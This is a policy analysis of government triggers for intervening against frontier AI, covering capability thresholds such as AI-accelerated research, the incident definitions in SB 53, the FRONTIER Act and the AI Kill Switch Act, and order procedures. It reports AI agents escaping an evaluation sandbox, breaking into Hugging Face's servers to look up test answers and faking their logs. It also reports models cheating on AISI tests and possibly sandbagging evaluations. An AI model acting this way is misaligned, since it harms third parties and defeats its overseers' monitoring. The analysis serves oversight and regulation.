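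All three companies have a level for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it differently. One of the two tests for OpenAI's Critical level is that a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's level is progress substantially faster than historical rates, and Anthropic's is twice the baseline rate. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would have reached Anthropic's level and arguably Google DeepMind's, but would still be well short of that OpenAI test.

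### A worked example: AI that speeds up AI research

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if it meets a two-part criterion called "dramatic acceleration".

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate has to be twice what the company would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
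2. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computers, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

The test for the first part uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. An analyst divides the recent rate of increase in scores by the rate across older models. If the index used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, the ratio is 1.9.

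Progress at twice the rate is very different from researchers who get twice as much done. An earlier version of the policy could have meant either, and Anthropic corrected the wording in April 2026, as its log of policy changes records (Anthropic (2026)). The difference is larger than it may look. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how productive researchers would have to be for overall progress to double:

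- Progress comes from more compute and from better methods. If compute grows at its old pace, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast.
- Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in the work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, which makes it four to nine times.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure by now may be around ten.

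Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve, which is close, though such informal reports are weak evidence. If methods and compute contribute equally, the same reasoning in reverse implies that doubling researchers' productivity raises overall progress by only about 20 per cent. A trigger based on the other reading would have fired much earlier.

### METR's assessment and Anthropic's filings

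In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the company's risk report from that month and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before taking it over completely.

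Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the best task-based evaluations were no longer informative. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but exceeding two overall still seemed plausible to it. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

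In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The criticism is mild in one sense, since 1.97 is below two. But a reader of the public version would have thought the margin was comfortable, and a regulator relying on that version would have had no reason to investigate further.

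METR published the review on 5 November together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

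On AECI, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable concern given the subject of the evidence, but it also means the public is likely to see less of the evidence when a finding is more alarming. METR cautioned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

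Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed within days. On 2 November, it said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, that it had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until after it occurred, and that it might rewrite the policy (Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026)). On 9 November, it said in the documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, it announced in a further amendment that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the last two documents and points out that both can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's expectations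 for its research.

The words "or expect" made the difference, because on observed progress alone Anthropic could have gone on reporting a figure just under two. Cotra, who works for METR but took no part in the study and wrote in a personal capacity, concluded from the published version that the company had already crossed the threshold. The confidence interval includes two, so it fully supports neither side. With evidence this imprecise, a trigger's outcome depends mainly on who has the burden of proof, since a government could not have proved that there was a doubling and a company could not have proved that there wasn't.

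Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy's plan for this level is security research, fuller monitoring of the company's own AI development, checks on the models' behaviour, tests of its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

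Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November, Anthropic had met the threshold based on its expectations, but it had not said that any existing model had crossed it. Read literally, the duty might not yet apply, although Anthropic could commission a review anyway. A law that copied the threshold would have to specify whether its duties apply to a model or to the company.

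### California's proposed cap

The only government proposal aimed directly at this kind of acceleration comes from California. The recommendations of 18 November 2026 include a power to cap "the development and use" of recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California's announcement describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The recommendations also call for transparency into automated AI research. Like the shutdown power, the cap is not yet law.

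The definition sets the trigger late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement in much the same way, as a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point. If the cap applied only then, it would have had no effect in November 2026, when Anthropic declared its own threshold met while people were still directing the research. By the time a model needs no human input, a state agency may have little time left to set a limit.

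A cap that takes effect earlier would have to be based on something the state can measure. The amount of code produced would be a poor choice, since Anthropic's engineers already shipped eight times as much per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, while METR estimates only about a twofold increase in overall progress. A limit on the rate of progress would be hard to apply because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. The state could instead limit the computing power that AI agents use for research without a person approving each experiment. This can be measured, as training compute can, but a company could comply by having someone approve every experiment without reviewing it. The transparency duty may be more useful at first, because the state couldn't tell whether a company had reached any of these limits without its internal data.

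### How the measurements go wrong

A model's capability score depends on how hard testers try to bring the ability out, a process researchers call elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or giving it many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a test network on each independent attempt. Testers who allow one attempt would report a 10 per cent success rate, but an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88 per cent chance of getting in at least once. A threshold that doesn't state the number of attempts could refer to either figure.

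Developers have a reason to leave elicitation weak if a high score triggers a duty or an order. A law can reduce this incentive by having outsiders do the testing, or by presuming that a model has the ability if its developer hasn't tested properly. Outsiders also need sufficient access, and METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

A second error comes from the model, which could recognise a test and do worse on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI model could behave similarly without anyone designing it to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may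 have stronger hidden abilities. This doesn't show that any model has concealed a dangerous skill, but it makes a low score weaker evidence than it would be if the model couldn't recognise the test.

Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Once a model solves nearly every task in a set, its score shows only that its ability is at least that high, and the next model gets the same score even if it is far better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report for METR, found that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When Anthropic's task-based tests for automated research saturated, the company had to rely more on softer evidence, such as trends and the judgement of its staff. A law that named one benchmark and one passing score could be useless within a year, which is a fair defence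 of Anthropic's refusal to name them in its policy.

Weak elicitation, sandbagging and saturation all make a model look less capable than it is, which delays the trigger. Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to performance on messier work. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the second explanation is right, some of the rivals' high scores reflect preparation for the test.

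Competent evaluators disagree significantly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several estimates. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Six weeks before METR's study, documentation for one Anthropic model put it at 1.5 or more. Including newer internal models raised the figure for another model from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Regulators limited to public information would be measuring different models from the ones that worry them.

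### Dangerous ability and good safeguards

Capability triggers can prompt government intervention before anyone is hurt, as in the hospital example. For weapons that could cause a pandemic, and perhaps for runaway AI research, intervention may only help if it comes that early.

The main objection to capability triggers is that being able to cause harm is not the same as causing it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has said that its Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. A trigger that blocked any model with that ability would keep it from people who repair software as well as those who attack it. It would also treat developers that screen customers and filter dangerous requests the same as those that do neither, so developers would have one less reason to spend money on safeguards.

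Governments can address this objection by basing the trigger on the risk that remains after safeguards. A developer whose model reached the capability level would have to show that its safeguards work, and the government could intervene only if the developer failed to do so. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry take this form. For known chemical and biological weapons, they say a developer whose model has the ability should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. This seems the better design for misuse, because it leaves useful models on the market and puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information.

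Measuring the risk that remains after safeguards also requires testing the safeguards, and those tests have errors of their own. Developers test safeguards by red-teaming, or deliberately attacking them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons. In October 2026, it reported that it had met its goal of matching or beating the outsiders' combined findings. This is progress, though Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. Two months earlier, the company had disclosed that its filters had a gap it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. Any estimate of the risk after safeguards during that time would have been based on protection that was partly missing.

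The reply also works less well for automated research. A filter can refuse to help a stranger with a pathogen, but a developer using its own model to build the next one doesn't want to block that work. Monitoring and tighter security can reduce the chance of sabotage or theft, but they don't slow the research. If the speed itself is the danger, only a limit on the research would contain it.

### Open-weight models

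Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Researchers and small companies can then use and study the model without asking permission. But the developer can no longer screen users or watch for misuse, and anyone with modest skill can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. Because safeguards then reduce the risk only slightly, an open-weight model should be tested with them removed.

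A government can make a company switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall copies of released weights from thousands of private computers, so the trigger has to apply before release. The federal bills partly address this. The FRONTIER Act counts releasing weights as a possible "substantial modification", which calls for a catastrophic risk assessment, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts an open-source release as deployment. Neither provision covers models below the compute threshold.

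Testing before release can't cover everything, because an open model can become more dangerous afterwards. Other people can give it better tools or train it further, and it may gain skills it lacked when tested. A closed model can change in the same way, but its developer can test it again and withdraw it. The capability threshold for open models would therefore have to be lower, to leave a margin for later improvements. The size of that margin is a guess, and too large a margin would keep harmless models from people who would have used them well.

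## Behaviour triggers for models and their developers

A behaviour-based trigger depends on something a model or its developer has already done, so officials don't have to estimate what the model could do or wait until people are hurt. But somebody has to notice the conduct and tell the government, and the law has to separate serious misconduct from the small failures that AI agents produce every day.

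### Conduct of the model and conduct of the company

A model can switch off the software that monitors it even if the company developing it has followed every rule. The company can then break the law by reporting the incident late, even if the model did no harm.

The AI Kill Switch Act focuses mainly on how models behave. The government could step in if a model resisted shutdown, even if the developer had done nothing wrong. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some kinds of model conduct, but it penalises only what the developer does. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks the rules on safety frameworks, publication or reporting, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

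The remedies also differ. Restricting a dangerous model reduces the danger, while fining its developer may not. A fine is usually the better remedy for a late report, since shutting down a safe model would mostly hurt its users. Still, a company that hides an incident gives a regulator good reason to examine its models more closely.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The US House of Representatives text of 13 July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify. One is an event that meets the damage test of 10 deaths or $100 million, and the other three require no damage.

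Interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a model is a covered incident. A model copying itself to another machine to keep running would probably count. The clause isn't limited to interference by models, so an engineer ignoring the instruction might count too.

Under the bill, concealment counts when a model hides "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Deleting a log entry is an action, and investigators can establish that it happened. It is less clear what would count as hiding a capability, because the obvious example is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), and the bill excludes events that occur in tests.

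A loss-of-control scenario is one in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples:

- acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context"
- changing its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining access to its own weights without permission

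The word "including" introduces these examples, so a court could read the general definition to cover any unintended goal. If a programmer asks an agent to fix software until it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the tests, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The definition does not require the result to be serious.

### Critical safety incidents in California and Congress

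By October 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted incident-reporting laws for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The incident list in the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, closely resembles California's, as CounselStack reproduces it, but is far broader because it omits two conditions.

| Event | SB 53 (in force) | FRONTIER Act (House bill, not enacted) | AI Kill Switch Act (House bill, not enacted) |
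|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always | Only if the model itself gains access |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always, but the bill doesn't define it | When the model pursues an unintended goal |
| Deceiving the developer | If it subverts controls or monitoring and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | As SB 53 | Any concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism |
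| Resisting shutdown | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Always |
| Exclusion for tests | Only for deception, in an evaluation designed to elicit it | As SB 53 | For every event, in "red-teaming or other structured testing" |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also list harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Both have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin (2025) sets out the Californian deadlines.

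California lawmakers added SB 53's injury conditions by amendment, limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature bill analysis. This makes little sense for stolen weights, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy. The state would want to know on the day of the theft, but SB 53 doesn't require a report under that heading until somebody has been hurt. By then the developer may not be able to tell which copy of the model caused the harm.

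The deception clause is the only one in SB 53 that can cover a near miss, because it requires increased risk, not injury. New York's bill, as it stood in 2025, would have applied a similar test to every category of incident, requiring "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that incidents could include events that had not yet led to harm.

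### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The first big test of these definitions came in July 2026. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several of its models to measure how well they could exploit security flaws. The evaluation was meant to be isolated from the internet, but agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, although its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

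The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first statement that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The company reported no effect on its customers' data, and nobody has reported an injury.

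OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- Late May. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, although the company had not allowed either.
- 27 June. A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to agents and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- 5 July. The security team opened an incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The people leading the response didn't know how much the agents were communicating. The team made repairs, and the tests resumed.
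- 11 July. Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.
- 16 July. Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, disclosed it publicly.
- 19 July. Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation runs.
- 20 and 21 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, notified Hugging Face and told the public.

The first steps to stop the runs came 22 days after the June alert, and for the last eight of those days the agents had been inside another company's servers. OpenAI conceded that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It has since adopted its own behaviour-based trigger, under which responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

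### Applying the definitions

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to the state. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The clause on loss of control could not apply because there was no death or injury.

It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. Mission Local also reports that METR's later investigation found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not false logs. The conduct must also have shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A good lawyer could argue that it did,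 because about 700 agents had joined an attack on a company without any human telling them to. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their findings, so the answer might be different now.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the incident would almost certainly have counted as a loss of control, provided the models were large enough for the bill to cover. The 72 hours for reporting it would have started when the developer learned enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, but the bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If the period began with the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's disclosure two days later was in time. If what the on-call staff knew on 27 June was enough, the report was due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. Under the 15-day deadline in the other two texts, it would have been due on 12 July, one day after that first run.

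Officials responded to the incident without any AI-specific trigger. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. General powers like these let officials find out what happened, but officials used them only after OpenAI had disclosed the hack.

### Whether an escape from a test counts

The AI Kill Switch Act might not apply to the incident, because the bill covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and the incident began in a test. In other respects, the agents' conduct appears to fit the Act very well. They pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended and faked logs, which concealed their actions from monitoring.

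A company could make a strong argument from the bill's wording that the exclusion applies. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets three further requirements, one of which is "a controlled environment". The drafters would not have needed to list that requirement if structured testing always took place in a controlled environment. So "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined, seems to include tests in environments that the developer doesn't control. On this reading, the agents were still taking OpenAI's test while they were inside Hugging Face's servers.

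The opposing argument is that the reason for exempting testing no longer applies once a model attacks a company that never agreed to take part. Developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a law that punished them for finding it would discourage testing. But a court could say that the test ended at the boundary OpenAI had set for it, and that everything beyond that happened "outside" testing. This seems the better reading, but it is contestable, and an official who wanted to issue an order within hours would have to rely on it.

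The agents first reached the internet during training runs in May and June. The exclusion covers only testing, so the bill might apply to those episodes, which did little harm, but not to the attack on Hugging Face. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack, so they probably hadn't considered a test that affected outside systems. They could fix the problem by ending the exclusion when a model gains access to a system whose owner has not consented to the test.

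### Why these triggers need a severity floor

A trigger that counted any unintended goal as loss of control would fire constantly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on cyber tasks and counted any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat. Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1 per cent, with 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

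Cheating rates in tests like these can't be taken as rates for ordinary work, which may give models less reason to cheat. But if a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and cheated a hundred times less often than in AISI's tests, agents running on the first of these models would still cheat about 900 times a day, and agents running on the second about 1,400 times. Under a literal reading of the AI Kill Switch Act, each case could be a covered incident with its own report. The Secretary would have grounds for an order against almost any large developer on almost any day. The bill's requirement that an order be proportionate helps, but the Secretary would still choose which company to act against. Anthropic was worried about this kind of discretion when it proposed a floor of 50 casualties.

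A threshold based on the cheating rate wouldn't work well either, because the rate depends on the test and partly on luck. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4 per cent of runs. With 475 runs, chance alone can move each model's rate by about three percentage points in either direction. A 12 per cent threshold would have triggered intervention for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.5, although the two may well behave the same.

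Lawmakers can't ignore cheating, though, because OpenAI named it as a main cause of the Hugging Face attack. The agents were trying to look up answers. An agent that deletes a failing test may do so for the same reason as an agent that breaks into another company, so the minimum threshold for intervention has to depend on what the agent did and whose systems it affected.

SB 53's threshold of bodily injury is too high for a behaviour trigger, because it excluded the most serious incident so far. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested a lower threshold in August. The proposal would extend the law to models in training or evaluation, and cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" may bring in failed attempts, and investigators can usually establish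 whether a model attacked someone else's system. But the proposal leaves out damage to the developer's own systems. Agents that took over OpenAI's research systems and went no further would not meet the threshold, even if they had copied the weights of an unreleased model. A short list of events, such as intrusion into an outside system, unauthorised access to weights and the disabling of a monitor, would cover more of the dangerous cases and still exclude the deleted test.

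### When a company breaks its own rules

Triggers based on company conduct are easier to apply, because a regulator can compare what a company did with a document or a date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to comply with the safety framework it publishes. Each day of a violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and the Attorney General could also seek an injunction. SB 53 has the same maximum per violation, but Skadden's description of it includes no daily multiplier. A company with annual revenue of just over $500 million, the smallest subject to SB 53's framework duty, would pay at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue for one violation.

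In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Such disputes depend on commitments the company wrote itself, so a developer with a precise framework takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework. This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that incentive by having officials set minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also require a developer that made a significant change to its framework to publish a justification within 30 days.

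The bill also forbids a developer to knowingly make an inaccurate statement, or "convey a false impression", in the report that accompanies a new model. The second phrase could cover a true but misleading statement, such as saying that a model passed 19 safety tests without mentioning that it failed a twentieth. The bill exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

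### A release that OpenAI delayed

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it re-examined its safety practices, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, because the model had reached a threshold for dangerous cyber ability.

Astra's test results would not have set off any of the triggers above. Reaching a capability level isn't a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, or a critical safety incident under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. This is mostly sensible, since a developer that finds a problem before release and holds the model back has done what the public would want.

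Each developer still decides whether to release a model, and a less careful one could release a model with the same test results. Rules on company conduct could partly close this gap by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework barred the release of a model that failed certain safety tests, releasing it would break the law. The test results would then have legal force, although failing the tests would not itself be a trigger.

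OpenAI has also been inconsistent about stopping work when its models misbehave. It paused a pre-release model after a separate escape that it described on 20 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But in June its staff had let the hacking evaluation continue.

### Vague words and missing reports

Critics of behaviour-based triggers can object first to the bill's wording. To prove that a model concealed an "intention", an official has to show that it had one, and a developer can reply that software has no intentions. The best evidence is often the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In the Hugging Face case, one agent wrote that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. But written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. Asking the model afterwards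 is no better. AISI found that models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes seemed to have misunderstood the rules. The simplest answer is to delete "intention" from the bill, because the list already includes concealing an action, which investigators can check against logs.

A more serious objection is that the government hears about most of this conduct from the company responsible. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. For example, Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. If a model hides its behaviour well, the people who are supposed to report it will not know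 about it. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

Reporting duties can even discourage monitoring, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents to report than one that doesn't. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A law that penalises only known incidents would give other developers a reason to leave such systems off. OpenAI's own proposal to California answers this objection well, since it would require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation, making failure to monitor a violation in itself.

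Near-miss reporting also helps if companies can report without fear. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days to a system that NASA runs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request, favoured a "trust but verify" approach. It suggested a registry of AI incidents similar to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel.

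Under the AI Kill Switch Act, any event that a company must report is also grounds for an order against it, so an honest report could get the company's model shut down. The FRONTIER Act requires reports on a broad range of incidents but reserves emergency orders for an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer can report a near miss without giving the government grounds to stop its model. Separating reporting from emergency orders in this way is probably more useful than any single change to the definitions.

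Employees are another source of information. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who go to the attorney general or a federal authority. Workers can sue a company that violates their rights and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents on the internet, as someone at OpenAI did in May, might not qualify.

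Outside assessors can look for problems that a company would rather not find, provided the company doesn't set the terms. OpenAI brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first warnings in May and the week OpenAI discovered the intrusion. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

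California's SB 813, which passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, creates a licensing system for such assessors. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed assessor and provide whatever records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The assessor would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access, and officials could demand an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. An assessor that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

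## From trigger to order

After an assessor refers a model to the Secretary of Commerce, someone must still decide whether to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the EU AI Act each set out a process for getting from the first warning to an order. They differ in who decides and what evidence is required, and only the EU's process is law.

| Text and status in December 2026 | First report to officials | Who decides | What the decider must find | How the company can object |
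|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill, not enacted) | Developer, within 15 days of learning of an incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident "has occurred" | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, answer within 5 days; appeals court petition within 60 days of the order |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, not enacted) | Developer, within 72 hours; licensed assessor, within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Request for a hearing within 10 days, decision within 30 days of the request; court review after a final order |
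| Anthropic's draft (discussion text) | Outside evaluator, within 72 hours | Federal judge | An imminent risk that no alternative could prevent | In court, before any order |
| EU AI Act (in force; powers over these models since August 2026) | Developer, "without undue delay" | European Commission | That withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | EU courts, within two months |

California's SB 53 isn't in the table because it gives nobody the power to stop a model. In the text on Counsel Stack, its reporting deadlines (15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger) start when the developer discovers the incident. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee counted the 15 days from the incident. The enacted wording is more lenient, since a developer that takes a month to notice an incident has about six weeks from when it happened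 to report it.

### Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act before hearing objections. In the US House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security also would not have to wait for the company's 15-day report, since the bill lets officials investigate and issue subpoenas.

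A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but the bill sets no deadline for its decision.

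The bill doesn't say when an order ends. If engineers fix the fault on the tenth day, the time for a petition has passed, and nothing obliges the Secretary to look at the model again. The company would have to rely on the Secretary's goodwill or on a court whose task is to review the original decision. A clause requiring the Secretary to reconsider after a repair would remove the problem and add little burden.

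### Orders under the FRONTIER Act

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. A final order, the second stage, requires a written finding that states the facts behind it. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, officials must apply them to the model before that finding.

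An assessor's referral isn't required for any of this, so the Secretary could also act against developers too small to need an assessor. If the developer objects and everyone uses all the time allowed, the procedure runs as follows:

- Day 0. The Secretary serves the provisional order, and it takes effect at once.
- Day 10. The developer's time to ask for a hearing runs out.
- Day 40. The Secretary's time to hold the hearing and decide runs out.
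- Day 45. The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.
- Day 135. A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it, which takes a new finding and adds at most 90 days.

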